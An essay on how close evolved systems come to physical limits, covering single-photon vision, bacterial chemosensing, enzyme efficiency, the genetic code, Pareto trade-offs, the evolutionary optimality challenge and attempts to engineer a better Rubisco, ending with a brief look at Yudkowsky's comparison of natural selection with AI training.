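Light comes in indivisible units called photons, so no detector can respond to less than one. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne measured the faintest flashes that people could see after sitting in the dark. Reichardt's *Quantum Sensitivity of Light Receptors in the Compound Eye of the Fly* gives their result as 54 to 148 photons at the front of the eye. After allowing for photons that never reach a rod's pigment, Hecht and his colleagues concluded that the rods absorbed only 5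 to 14. The flash covered about 500 rods. If seven photons land at random among 500 rods, the chance that any two hit the same rod is only 4 percent, so a single photon must be enough to make a rod respond.

They also estimated the threshold without relying on estimates of how much light is lost inside the eye. Even with a steady lamp, the number of photons in each flash varies by chance. If a person who needs to absorb only one photon sees half of the flashes at a given brightness, they will see 29 percent at half that brightness and 75 percent at double it. For a person who needs six, the figures are 7 and 97 percent. The steepness of the measured curves of detection against brightness pointed to a threshold of roughly five to seven photons. Later estimates vary more. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* gives a range from a few photons to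 several tens, partly because the models behind the estimates are poorly constrained.

A threshold above one photon isn't necessarily a defect. Heat sometimes changes a pigment molecule in the same way as light does, and the rod produces the same signal in either case. If people perceived every such signal, they would see flashes in complete darkness.

*Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a person can notice a single photon. The light source produced photons in pairs, so a camera could detect one while the other went to the eye. Three young men heard two beeps 0.8 seconds apart, chose which one came with light, and rated their confidence. They were right in 51.6 percent of 2,420 single-photon trials, and guessing would do at least as well in about 5.5 percent of such experiments. When they were most confident, they were right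 60 percent of the time (p = 0.001).

Only about 6 percent of those photons produced a signal in the retina, so someone who noticed every signal and guessed the rest would score 53 percent, not much more than the men's 51.6 percent. The men's confident answers were no better than chance when the camera had detected no photon, so they were probably not using some other cue. But the strongest result comes from only about 250 trials, and none of the three men reached a significant score alone. Researchers who ran another experiment with a single-photon source concluded that people detected hardly any of the photons. It is therefore not well established that a person can notice a single photon, although it is well established that a rod can respond to one.

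The eye as a whole is further from the physical limit than its rods are. According to the 1942 figures, rods absorb only about one in ten of the photons that reach the eye, so an eye that lost none could detect flashes about ten times fainter. The rods are also part of the backward retina, which has a blind spot.

### The Berg–Purcell limit

The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by swimming towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals. In *Physics of Chemoreception* (1977), Berg and Purcell worked out how accurately any cell could measure a concentration.

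Suppose a cell could count every molecule of a nutrient in a volume of about a³, where a is the cell's radius. At concentration c it would find about ca³ molecules. Diffusion makes that number vary by about its square root, so one count has a proportional error of 1/√(ca³). The cell can count again, but it has to wait for different molecules to drift in, which takes about a²/D, where D is the molecules' diffusion constant. In a time T it can make DT/a² independent counts, and averaging n counts divides the error by √n. The smallest possible error is therefore about

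1/√(caDT)

If a typical nutrient is present at one micromole per litre, a cube with sides equal to the radius of a cell, here a thousandth of a millimetre, contains about 600 nutrient molecules (ca³). A single count of them is off by 4 percent. New molecules replace these every millisecond, so the cell could reduce the error to 1 percent in 17 milliseconds by averaging repeated counts.

A cell appears to need receptors on very little of its surface to come close to this limit. Berg and Purcell calculated that 3,100 small receptors, covering less than a thousandth of the cell's surface, would catch half as many molecules as a surface that absorbed everything. This is because a molecule that misses a receptor usually bumps into the cell many more times before it drifts away.

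*E. coli* swims straight for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. If the concentration of an attractant is rising, it swims straight for longer. Berg and Purcell took the weakest changes in concentration that bacteria had responded to in several experiments and calculated how long a perfect sensor would need to detect them. The times ranged from under 0.1 to 1.4 seconds, close to the duration of a straight swim, so they concluded that the design "appears to be nearly optimum". *Sense and sensitivity* (2015) still described the bacterium's sensing as very near the physical limit.

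Their calculation shows that a perfect sensor could do the job in the time available. It doesn't show that the bacterium has one.

### How much information E. coli gets

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, measured what the bacterium actually achieves. A swimming cell needs to know how fast the concentration is changing. In a shallow gradient, the most it can learn about this per second is proportional to

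r × g² × v² × τ²

where r is the number of molecules that arrive per second, g is the steepness of the gradient, v is the cell's typical speed along it, and τ is how long the cell keeps its heading. The team tracked swimming cells to measure speed and heading. They then held other cells still, changed the concentration around them, and used fluorescent proteins to follow the internal signal that controls tumbling. The strength of that signal and its random fluctuations determine how much information it can carry.

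In shallow gradients, the signal in *E. coli* carried at most about 1.4 percent of the information available from arriving molecules. The share rose to about 10 percent in the steepest gradient considered, where even a poor sensor does fairly well. The cell's own signalling added much more noise than the arrival of molecules did. The summary of the published version, *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (Kamino, 2026), gives the same hundredfold gap in information.

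The arrangement of bacterial receptors had already suggested that Berg and Purcell were wrong. They predicted that receptors would be spread widely over the cell, which would be the best arrangement if counting molecules were the bottleneck, but bacteria pack them into dense clusters. Mattingly and colleagues also reconsidered a marine bacterium that an earlier study had placed within a factor of about six of the limit. That study assumed that the cell averages over only a tenth of a second. If the cell can average for as long as it keeps its heading, it is about 90 times further from the limit.

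The gap may exist because the cell has to sense many chemicals over a wide range of concentrations, or because a more accurate sensor would use too much energy. Mattingly and colleagues suggest measuring mutants and unusually good individual cells. If some of these cells come much closer to the limit, energy use or competing tasks would explain the gap better than an unavoidable constraint.

The maximum speed at which the bacterium can climb a gradient toward food grows with the square root of the information, so a hundredfold loss of information slows it by at most a factor of about ten. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, reports that an ideal cell climbed only a few times faster in the team's simulations.

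*Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (Endres, 2026) argues that the bacterium's strategy tolerates noise. The bacterium picks directions at random and changes only how long it swims, without ever estimating which way the food lies. Noise lengthens some swims and shortens others, and in a shallow gradient these errors cancel on average. This explains why a noisy cell still makes progress, but a better sensor might still help. A cell with less noise could react more strongly to the same change in concentration, which may be why an ideal cell does better in simulation.

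The bacterium could still have the best sensor possible under its constraints. NWO (2015), the Dutch research council, reported a theory in which time, energy and the proteins that store the receptors' measurements each limit accuracy. In this theory, an optimal cell has no surplus of any of them, and *E. coli*'s network fits that prediction. *Bacterial sensors poised at criticality* (2026) describes receptor clusters that operate near a point where strong amplification balances fast response. Neither result conflicts with the 1 percent figure, which compares the cell with the limit set by physics alone.

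### Other cells that sense their surroundings

Mugler and Rose (2026), in *Cell sensing*, review similar limits for other cells. Amoebae that crawl towards a chemical would need to measure it for at least three seconds to perform as they do, and they take about that long to respond. The same kind of evidence misled people into thinking that *E. coli* was close to the limit, and Mugler and Rose ask whether more complex cells are also far from it.

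There is better evidence that some cancer cells come close to a physical limit. They release a chemical and detect which side of the cell the surrounding fluid carries it to, which lets them move downstream. At the measured flow, a cell would have to average the signal for about 15 hours to reduce its error to even 30 percent, and the cells do migrate over about 15 hours. Theory also successfully predicts when the method should fail, which is more convincing than the match between the two times. It should fail above roughly 50 cells per cubic millimetre, because neighbours release too much of the same chemical. Cells at that density moved downstream, but at five times the density they moved upstream, apparently because a different way of sensing the flow took over.

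Cells are far from the physical limit in measuring temperature. A cell could in principle measure temperature to one part in a million in less than a microsecond, but some bacteria are off by about 10 percent. Nobody cites this as a failure of selection, since a bacterium probably has little use for such precision. So closeness to a physical limit is informative only where greater accuracy would have been useful.

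### A few perfect enzymes and many moderate ones

An enzyme cannot act on a molecule until the two meet. Berg and Purcell give the rate at which a small patch of radius s on a surface catches molecules as 4Dsc per second, where D is the molecules' diffusion coefficient and c is their concentration. A patch with a radius of one nanometre would catch about 2.4 billion molecules per second at a concentration of one mole per litre, and proportionally fewer at realistic concentrations. Biochemists usually put the limit for enzymes between 100 million and 10 billion per second at one mole per litre, depending on the molecules.

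To compare an enzyme with this limit, biochemists divide its top speed (k_cat, the number of molecules it converts per second when substrate is plentiful) by the substrate concentration at which it reaches half that speed (K_M). CSB/SJU's *Enzymes with kcat/Km values close to diffusion controlled* lists some of the fastest. The last row comes from BioNumbers' *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes*.

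| Enzyme | k_cat/K_M (per second, per mole per litre) |
|---|---|
| Crotonase | 280 million |
| Triose phosphate isomerase | 240 million |
| Acetylcholinesterase | 160 million |
| Carbonic anhydrase | 83 million |
| Median enzyme | About 100,000 |

The fastest enzymes come within about tenfold of the rough figure of 2.4 billion, while the median is more than 20,000 times below it. The median comes from *The moderately efficient enzyme* (2011), in which Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues collected values for several thousand enzymes. About 60 percent of the values lay between 1,000 and one million. Even the enzymes next to triose phosphate isomerase in the pathway that breaks down sugar are only moderately efficient.

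Weak selection could explain much of why most enzymes work more slowly than physical limits allow. Jeremy Knowles, who studied triose phosphate isomerase, held that most enzymes are under no pressure to work faster because their pathway already meets the cell's needs, according to the biochemist's blog Sandwalk (2012). In a simple model, a pathway's output is proportional to e/(1 + e), where e is an enzyme's capacity relative to the rest of the pathway. Doubling the enzyme's speed raises output by 33 percent when e is 1, by 5 percent when e is 10, and by only 0.05 percent when e is 1,000. If fitness rises a tenth as much as output, the last improvement has a selection coefficient of 0.00005. In a population of N = 10,000, that is half of 1/N, so genetic drift largely determines whether the improvement spreads.

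Bar-Even and colleagues found that enzymes in secondary metabolism, which makes substances a cell needs only in certain conditions, are on average about 30 times slower than those in central metabolism. Selection should be stronger in central metabolism, which could explain the difference, but the two groups also catalyse different reactions, so some of it may come from chemistry.

Weak selection is a less complete explanation for slow enzymes in bacteria. *E. coli* has an effective population size (N) of 400 million, so a selection coefficient of 0.00005 is 20,000 times 1/N, and selection would act on it reliably. *Ch19 Pathways* (2022) adds that making enzymes takes a lot of resources, so one would expect efficient ones, since a cell can make less of a faster enzyme. Some reactions are probably hard to speed up, and a faster enzyme may be less accurate or less stable. Rubisco, the slow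 enzyme plants use to capture carbon dioxide, is under strong selection but still far from the limit.

### One genetic code in a million

The genetic code translates groups of three DNA letters, called codons, into the amino acids that make up proteins. There are 64 codons and only 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have several codons. If a cell misreads one letter, it often still inserts the right amino acid or one with similar chemistry.

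In 1998, Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst published a test of how well the genetic code limits the damage from one-letter errors. For every possible error, they squared the change in the amino acid's polarity (roughly, how readily it mixes with water), then averaged the results. They compared the real code with a million alternatives, which they made by shuffling the amino acids among the existing blocks of codons. Only about one alternative in a million did better than the real code.

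That number depends on how Freeland and Hurst weighted the errors. Cells misread some positions and confuse some letters more often than others, and Freeland and Hurst gave the common errors more weight. When all errors counted equally, about one code in 10,000 did better than the real one. *On the efficiency of the genetic code after frameshift mutations* repeated the test in 2018 with a million random codes, and the real code beat more than 99.99 percent of them. But the paper calls the original error rates rather crude and points out that chemical similarity has more than one dimension.

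The real code's ranking also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code* criticises earlier studies for considering only codes with the same blocks as the real one, although some organisms have codes that break this pattern. Even a one-in-a-million code is not the best of those with the same blocks, because there are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to assign 20 amino acids to 20 blocks. If one in a million is better than the real code, more than two trillion are. *Evolution of the genetic code* (2007) shows that simple swaps of two amino acids would improve the real code, and places it about halfway up a moderately high peak in the fitness landscape. Today such a swap would alter thousands of proteins at once and almost certainly kill the cell, so the code stays as it is.

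It is also uncertain whether selection for resistance to errors produced the pattern. Early cells may have used fewer amino acids and given each new one some of the codons of a chemically related one, so that similar amino acids ended up with similar codons as a by-product. *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness* defends an explanation of this kind. In *Exceptional error minimization in putative primordial genetic codes*, Novozhilov and Koonin (2009) reconstructed possible early codes with 10 amino acids and found them exceptionally resistant to errors, so the real code may have inherited much of its resistance from a simpler one.

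Species can also differ in which codons they use for the same amino acid, and some codons make errors less harmful. Marquez, Smit and Knight (2005) examined nearly 900 species in *Do universal codon-usage patterns minimize the effects of mutation and translation error?* and found that codon use does not minimise the effects of errors. Selection for this kind of resistance therefore seems too weak today to outweigh other influences on codon use, though it may have been stronger when early cells made more mistakes. The genetic code limits damage remarkably well, but this is weaker evidence of optimisation than "one in a million" suggests.

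### Triangles of traits

Most organs have more than one task, so no single physical limit applies. A design is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better at one task without being worse at another. In 2012 Oren Shoval and colleagues proposed a way to look for such designs without measuring performance. *Learning Extremal Representations with Deep Archetypal Analysis* summarises the best compromises as weighted averages of "archetypes", each of which is the best design for one task.

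Suppose each species is a point on a graph of two traits, and each task has an archetype, the combination of traits that performs it best. Performance at a task falls with distance from its archetype. With three tasks, the archetypes form the corners of a triangle. Moving a species from outside the triangle to the nearest point on its edge brings it closer to all three corners, so it improves at every task. Selection should therefore push species into the triangle. With two tasks, species should lie along the line between the two archetypes.

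*The Mass-Longevity Triangle* (Szekely, Korem and colleagues, 2015) plots body mass against lifespan for 2,105 species of birds and mammals. The species roughly fill a triangle, with bats, shrews and whales near the corners. The argument for straight edges assumes that performance falls equally in every direction from its peak. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues, 2013) relaxes this assumption and finds that the edges usually curve only mildly, unless performance is far more sensitive to change in some directions than in others.

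The main difficulty is statistical, because a triangle can be drawn around any cloud of points. Researchers therefore test whether the real data fill a triangle better than shuffled data do, where shuffling means randomly reassigning each trait's values among the species. But shuffling also removes the resemblance between related species. All bats inherited much of their body plan from one ancestor, as did all whales, so a few groups that drifted apart long ago can form the corners of a triangle without any optimisation. In 2021 Mengyi Sun and Jianzhi Zhang tested the standard software on real and simulated data without such optimisation and found that it very often reported a significant fit. They also blamed researchers' freedom to try different numbers of corners and different ways of analysing the data.

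Whales, shrews and bats live in very different ways, and trade-offs between those ways of life are plausible, but a triangle alone is weak evidence for them. Researchers could test for trade-offs more rigorously by identifying the tasks beforehand, measuring how well species perform them, and accounting for common ancestry.

### Whether the best cases are typical

Selection probably acted strongly on rods and the fastest enzymes for hundreds of millions of years. They could also improve gradually, because a little more pigment in a rod or a slightly better fit between an enzyme and its target helps immediately. These conditions make it easier to approach a limit, but they don't guarantee it. *E. coli* has enormous populations and benefits from following chemicals, yet its sensor loses about 99 percent of the available information in shallow gradients.

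The systems that come close to physical limits also each have a single task that researchers can measure, though this may be partly because of how researchers choose cases. Nobody can say how close a liver is to a physical limit, because nobody has derived a limit that covers all its functions.

Bar-Even's team gathered data on thousands of enzymes, enough to show how misleading a choice of cases can be. If the logarithms of the enzymes' efficiencies followed a bell curve with the median and spread given above, about 4 percent of the efficiencies would exceed 100 million. A collection of 2,000 enzymes would then include about 80 this efficient, more than enough to fill a textbook table, even though the typical enzyme would be about a thousand times less efficient. Readers of that table would learn what selection can achieve, but little about how often it does so.

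To estimate how often evolved systems come close to physical limits, researchers would have to choose the traits and the standard of success before measuring, and publish the results for traits that fall short. Estimating how common design flaws are would require the same precautions, since people notice examples like the giraffe's recurrent laryngeal nerve and the human sinuses because they look badly designed.

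## Whether an engineer could do better: the evolutionary optimality challenge

A trait that looks like a design flaw may be a real one, or it may have a function that nobody has discovered. To help tell these cases apart, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, proposed asking why a supposed improvement to the human body has not already evolved. They called this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) revised it in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*.

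The challenge concerns enhancements, which make part of a healthy body work better than normal or add an ability such as sensing magnetic fields. Repairing a broken part is usually easier, because a doctor can compare it with a working one. The challenge also applies to attempts to improve other organisms.

### Three kinds of answer

Some improvements have not evolved because their drawbacks outweighed their benefits for our ancestors. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy. A mutation that made it use more might have starved a hunter-gatherer in a bad year, whereas most people in rich countries can easily eat a little more. Bostrom and colleagues call this an altered trade-off. This reasoning would not justify a drug that lets people sleep less, because sleep has functions besides saving energy. Biologists understand those functions poorly,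 and eating more does not replace them.

Other improvements would have helped our ancestors too, but natural selection could not produce them. This is evolutionary incapacity, which takes three forms:

- Fundamental inability: no animal could grow a titanium skeleton. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals but have no way to join them into solid metal.
- Local optima: the better design lies across a fitness valley, as it would for people without an appendix if smaller appendixes really cause more deaths.
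- Lags: a useful variant has not had time to arise and spread.

Adaptation can lag for much longer than Bostrom and colleagues suggest. They write that a recessive mutation with a 0.1 percent advantage takes 9,200 generations to rise from 0.01 to 50 percent. That figure is correct if each copy of the mutation adds 0.1 percent to fitness. But a recessive mutation with the same advantage that starts at 0.01 percent of gene copies takes about ten million generations to reach 50 percent, even without drift.

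People may also want something that lowers fitness, a mismatch that Bostrom and colleagues call value discordance. Natural selection would hardly have favoured an easy way to switch off fertility, but many people want one, so contraceptives meet the challenge. A drug that made people more compassionate might meet it too, if compassion lowered the individual's fitness but was good for everyone else.

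This scheme does not list genetic drift separately. Drift should count as a fourth form of incapacity, because it can eliminate a slightly better variant even without a fitness valley or a shortage of time.

The loss of vitamin C synthesis fits several of these answers. If the loss was neutral, drift explains how the broken gene spread, and an altered trade-off explains why the loss later became dangerous. Incapacity explains why the gene has not come back, but an engineer could insert a whole working copy.

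The poor drainage of human sinuses is harder to explain. Human ancestors have walked upright for so long that evolutionary lag alone is not a convincing explanation. The harm may be too slight for selection to act on, or a better drain may require intermediate forms with lower fitness.

### How much an answer is worth

A good answer to the challenge makes an improvement more plausible but does not show that it works, and the change may still have side effects. If nobody can explain why a trait has not evolved, Bostrom and colleagues advise great caution, unless past use or animal experiments suggest that the change is safe. If the best explanation is that the change would do harm, they expect it to fail. If only some of the plausible explanations favour the change, they would weigh the probabilities or look for more evidence.

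One of their examples is the "Doogie" mouse, which geneticists engineered to have a better memory. The mice also became more sensitive to pain. The challenge would lead one to expect a hidden drawback like this if a better memory would have helped wild mice and a simple genetic change could provide it.

Powell and Buchanan objected in 2011 that the challenge relies on the false belief that evolution is optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overestimating selection would only make their test too strict. It would wrongly flag more changes, but those that passed would be more likely to be safe. They are right about that error, but the test can also be too lenient because, as Gould and Lewontin complained, plausible evolutionary stories are easy to invent. A company selling a memory drug could say that evolution limited memory to save energy, which matters less now that food is cheap. That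 answer would deserve little weight until someone had measured how much energy the drug's users burn and looked for other drawbacks.

### The argument from flaws, step by step

Design flaws also appear in a broader argument that engineers could improve on evolution:

1. A particular trait is a flaw.
2. Natural selection had the opportunity to remove it.
3. Therefore selection does not reliably produce optimal designs.
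4. Therefore a process with foresight could do better.

Step 1 is probably true of the broken vitamin C gene, at least where there are no schistosomes, but nobody has shown that it is true of the backward retina.

Evidence for step 2 can weaken step 1. The more chances selection had to replace a trait, the less likely it is that the alternative is really better. Suppose a biologist starts with even odds that it is better, and assumes that a worse alternative would never have spread. If selection had little opportunity and would have missed a better alternative 90 percent of the time, the probability that the alternative is better falls only slightly:

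0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

If selection had ample opportunity and would have missed the improvement only 10 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.09. Yeast, for example, has had ample opportunity to lose the gene whose deletion nearly halves its mutation rate, because mutations that break a gene must be common in such large populations. Yeast has kept the gene, which is a reason to suspect that losing it would be harmful in the wild.

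Human ancestors, by contrast, had almost no chance of regaining the vitamin C gene. Their case counts against the claim that organisms have the best possible designs, but not against the claim that selection picks the best of the variants that arise.

Step 3 follows if "reliably" means "always", because one flaw is enough to refute a claim about every case. If it means "usually", the argument needs a representative sample of traits, which nobody has.

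In one sense, step 4 follows from step 1 alone, because if a better alternative exists, a designer who knew of it and could build it would do better. But foresight helps only when the predictions are right. If a designer accepts a loss now for a later gain and the gain never comes, the change has only made the organism worse. Selection can work without anyone understanding the trait, because variants succeed or fail through their effects on whole organisms, including side effects. For a particular trait, step 4 therefore holds only if the designer knows what the trait does or tests the change thoroughly enough to find out.

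### An enzyme that captures the wrong gas

Biologists have spent decades trying to improve Rubisco, the enzyme through which most carbon enters living things. Rubisco attaches carbon dioxide to a five-carbon sugar called RuBP, and plants use the products to make sugars. Rubisco's typical published speed is about three reactions per second, compared with 20 to 80 for other central enzymes (de Pins, Malbranke and colleagues, 2025, *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life*). Plants compensate by making a lot of Rubisco, which accounts for 20 to 50 percent of the soluble protein in leaves (McDonald, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning–assisted directed evolution of plant Rubisco*).

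Rubisco also attaches oxygen to the sugar by mistake. This can make up a quarter of its reactions in land plants, according to *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* (Bouvier, Emms and colleagues, 2021). The waste product, phosphoglycolate, inhibits other enzymes, so plants recycle it through photorespiration, a process that spans three compartments of the cell. For every four carbon atoms in the waste, the plant recovers three and releases one as carbon dioxide. The process also uses energy and releases ammonia that the plant has to recapture. Bouvier and colleagues put the loss of productivity at up to 50 percent.

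Rubisco's failure to distinguish carbon dioxide from oxygen was harmless at first. According to de Pins and colleagues, when the enzyme appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the air contained more than 100,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide and less than one of oxygen. Before industrialisation, it contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide and 200,000 of oxygen. *The Diverse AAA+ Machines that Repair Inhibited Rubisco Active Sites* describes the enzyme's peculiar properties as an accident of natural history. That explains how the problem arose, but it is hard to see why selection has not solved it, given how long oxygen has been plentiful.

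### Nearly optimal, or slow to evolve?

In 2006 Guillaume Tcherkez, Graham Farquhar and John Andrews argued that Rubisco might already be nearly perfect. Carbon dioxide and oxygen are small molecules with few features to distinguish them, and Rubisco does not first hold them in a binding site. It can favour carbon dioxide only by stabilising the half-formed bond between the gas and the sugar. On their account, an enzyme that does this well also binds the resulting six-carbon molecule tightly and takes longer to split it, so a more selective Rubisco would be slower.

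Plants such as maize, which concentrate carbon dioxide around Rubisco, provide some evidence for a trade-off. In Bouvier and colleagues' data, Rubisco from these plants averages 4.2 reactions per second, compared with 3.2 in ordinary plants. But it is less selective, and in air it needs 27 percent more carbon dioxide to reach half its top speed, which almost cancels its speed advantage when the gas is scarce.

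The 2006 argument rested on data from only about 20 species. In 2019 Avi Flamholz and colleagues assembled measurements from about 300 and found a much weaker relation between the enzyme's speed and its selectivity. They still thought chemistry tightly constrained it, because its properties vary little and versions that capture carbon dioxide efficiently also capture oxygen efficiently.

Bouvier and colleagues pointed out that common ancestry could produce such correlations without any trade-off. After allowing for ancestry in 137 flowering plants, they found that speed and selectivity explained 8 percent of each other's variation, and that the strongest trade-off, between speed and affinity for carbon dioxide, explained about 31 percent. Across all the traits, ancestry explained 29.5 percent of the variation and the trade-offs together explained 9 percent.

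Bouvier's team attributes the effect of ancestry mainly to slow evolution. The gene for the main part of the enzyme Rubisco is in the chloroplast, where photosynthesis happens. Chloroplast genes evolve about ten times more slowly than genes in the nucleus, and plants inherit them from one parent without recombination. Tcherkez and Farquhar replied in 2021 that growing conditions, not ancestry, mostly drive Rubisco's adaptation. Related plants often live in similar conditions, and selection may keep their enzymes alike. Bouvier's team counts such selection as part of the constraint from ancestry, so its figures cannot show how much of that constraint is due to slow evolution.

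De Pins and colleagues searched for faster natural versions of Rubisco by screening nearly 500, mostly from bacteria and other microbes. No enzyme from a living species clearly exceeded 30 reactions per second at 30°C, though an ancestral version they reconstructed reached 33. The fastest enzymes mostly came from organisms that live with little oxygen or concentrate carbon dioxide. The team concludes that Rubisco is probably Pareto-optimal, meaning that no property can be improved without worsening another.

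The survey is strong evidence that nature contains no very fast Rubisco, but weaker evidence that none is possible. All natural versions descend from a common ancestor, and other possible versions may never have evolved. The survey also measured only speed, so it could not show whether a particular enzyme could become faster without losing affinity or selectivity.

It is also unclear from Rubisco's chemistry whether an engineer could improve the enzyme. Cummins, Kannappan and Gready (2018), in *Directions for Optimization of Photosynthetic Carbon Fixation*, suggested that Rubisco might be less constrained than most researchers believed. In a commentary on their paper, Tcherkez, Bathellier and colleagues (2018) described the current understanding of its chemical mechanism as limited.

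### A shorter route for the waste product

Engineers can reduce the losses from Rubisco's mistakes without changing Rubisco itself. Paul South, Amanda Cavanagh, Helen Liu and Donald Ort reported doing this in tobacco in 2019. They added enzymes that break down the resulting waste inside the chloroplast, which releases its carbon dioxide close to Rubisco. They also reduced the amount of a transporter that exports the waste to the normal recycling route. In replicated field trials, many of the altered lines produced over 40 percent more biomass than ordinary tobacco. The new pathways also increased the light-use efficiency of photosynthesis by about 20 percent.

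Evolutionary incapacity is a plausible reason why tobacco had not already evolved this. The best design used an enzyme from a green alga, which tobacco had no ready way to acquire, and moved a second enzyme into the chloroplast. The order of the changes also matters, because losing the transporter would be harmful until the new enzymes were in place. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Photorespiratory Engineering from an Evolutionary Perspective*, report that plants without the transporter accumulate the waste and photosynthesise less.

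Altered trade-offs and value discordance may also contribute. Photorespiration is closely tied to the plant's use of nitrogen and gives it an outlet for excess energy in sudden bright light, and a wild plant in poor soil might need these benefits more than a fertilised crop does. Farmers also want tobacco leaves, whereas a wild plant's fitness depends on its seeds. The trials are good evidence that engineers can make tobacco better for farmers, but did not test whether the altered plants would do better in the wild.

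The approach has since worked in a food crop. In 2024 Katherine Meacham-Hensold and colleagues reported that potatoes with a similar shortcut produced about 30 percent more tuber mass in a season with heatwaves.

### Better versions of Rubisco

McDonald and colleagues tried to improve the enzyme itself. They used a machine-learning model trained on 12 million predicted protein structures to choose 49 promising positions in tobacco Rubisco. They made about 400 variants and put them into bacteria that accumulate a toxic amount of RuBP unless Rubisco uses it up.

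The best variant had one new amino acid and was 29 percent faster. Its efficiency in air, measured as k_cat/K_M, rose by 43 percent, so it also reaches half its top speed at about 10 percent less carbon dioxide. Speed and affinity therefore improved together, although Bouvier's team found the strongest trade-off between these two properties.

No known vascular plant has this change, even though a single-letter DNA mutation is often enough to produce it. The evolutionary optimality challenge gives a reason to suspect that the change has a hidden disadvantage in living plants. McDonald and colleagues showed that improved variants can assemble in chloroplasts, but they have not yet grown plants that permanently carry them.

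The model made the search much more efficient. Of the roughly 400 variants, 64 became more common when the bacteria depended on them, compared with 46 successes among about 500,000 variants in an earlier search using random mutations. McDonald and colleagues calculate a 1,700-fold improvement, but the two searches defined success differently, so the real advantage is uncertain. The model was much less useful for predicting how changes would work in combination. Bacteria with the five most successful changes grew slightly worse than those with the best single change, and bacteria with the top ten or twenty did not grow at all.

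Hoffmann, Knave and colleagues (2026), in *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium*, tested about 15,000 variants of a bacterial Rubisco and examined two of the best in detail. Both captured oxygen less efficiently, and one also processed carbon dioxide faster. They also found a possible fitness valley, in which three changes together slowed the bacteria's growth, as did a fourth alone, but all four together sped it up. Selection might have reached this combination by another route, but the experimenters could make it directly.

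These experiments make it unlikely that natural Rubiscos are the best their chemistry allows. Whether a better enzyme would improve the plant is a separate question. Two changes to another bacterial Rubisco increased its speed by 60 percent and its selectivity by 7 percent, and tobacco plants with this version grew up to twice as much as plants with the unmodified bacterial enzyme. But Huang and colleagues point out that the comparison was not with normal tobacco. They know of no one who has shown that a modified plant Rubisco catalyzes better in a living plant.

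### Repairs that backfired

Giving a plant a faster enzyme can leave it worse off. Biologists replaced tobacco's Rubisco with one from the bacterium *Halothiobacillus neapolitanus*, which is about twice as fast but has about an eighth of the affinity for carbon dioxide. The plants made 40 percent of the usual amount of enzyme and could live by photosynthesis only in air with 1 percent carbon dioxide, more than 20 times the normal level. In the bacterium, the enzyme works inside a compartment that concentrates carbon dioxide, but tobacco has no such compartment. Red algae have more selective Rubiscos, but *Not just Rubisco* reports that these need specialised helper proteins to fold.

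Photorespiration is also easy to misjudge. Its route through three compartments looks needlessly long, but glycolate oxidase, the enzyme for an early step, produces hydrogen peroxide and normally works in a compartment with plenty of catalase, which destroys peroxide. In one experiment, researchers moved this step into the chloroplast, and the plants suffered oxidative stress. When researchers also added catalase and one further enzyme to the chloroplast, the plants photosynthesised faster and grew larger.

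In rice, one shortcut reduced grain set, the share of flowers that produce grain. A later modification eased the problem by increasing the grains' capacity to take up sugar. Another shortcut, which included an enzyme to remove peroxide, raised the yield without reducing grain set.

Doctors once made a similar mistake with the thymus, a gland in the chest. In the first half of the twentieth century, many believed that a large thymus could suffocate infants, and they irradiated thousands of healthy children to shrink it, which raised the children's risk of thyroid cancer. A large thymus is normal in a healthy infant, but it looked abnormal because doctors compared it with those from autopsies of children whose illnesses had shrunk the gland. Jacques Miller did not show that the thymus is essential to the immune system until 1961.

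The crop changes that worked usually came with whatever the new design needed, such as catalase to destroy the peroxide or new enzymes to replace the route that engineers had partly blocked. In the failures, engineers improved one step in a plant that could not support the change. Whether a plant can support a change is easier to see afterwards than in advance. Biologists knew that glycolate oxidase makes peroxide, but they could not be sure how much a chloroplast would tolerate until they tried. Other problems take longer to appear, such as a shortcut's effect on rice grain, which cannot be seen until the plant flowers. McDonald's improved Rubisco has not yet been tested over the whole life of a plant.

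## What evolution shows about optimisers and what they produce

The tobacco trials show that engineers can sometimes improve on evolution. Some writers on AI draw wider conclusions because natural selection and AI training are both optimisers, processes that search among options and keep those that score higher on some criterion. Yudkowsky and others have argued from evolution that intelligent designers can far surpass it, that an optimiser's products need not pursue its criterion, and that AI training is similar enough to natural selection to share this problem. Design flaws are evidence for the first claim but hardly bear on the other two.

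### Yudkowsky's argument from the limits of evolution

In *An Alien God* and *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, both from 2007, Yudkowsky contrasts selection, which finds designs by testing whatever mutations occur, with people, who can work out which changes are worth trying. He notes that evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only three times. The biologist Cynthia Kenyon told him that a graduate student can do things in an hour that evolution would not do in a billion years.

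Yudkowsky writes that a human engineer would have made taste depend on what the body needs, so that lettuce would taste delicious to someone short of vitamins. Our ancestors were reliably short of calories, so selection spread a liking for them. Yudkowsky does not estimate the resources a body would need to sense every nutrient and adjust taste to match. Without that estimate, his alternative isn't yet evidence of a design flaw, even though it sounds better.

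He concedes that nobody can build a self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly. Engineers have made rockets, transistors and nuclear power plants, which selection probably never would, but a rocket is not an improved version of a bird. Whether engineers can improve on a particular organ is a separate question, and for AI the relevant organ is the brain.

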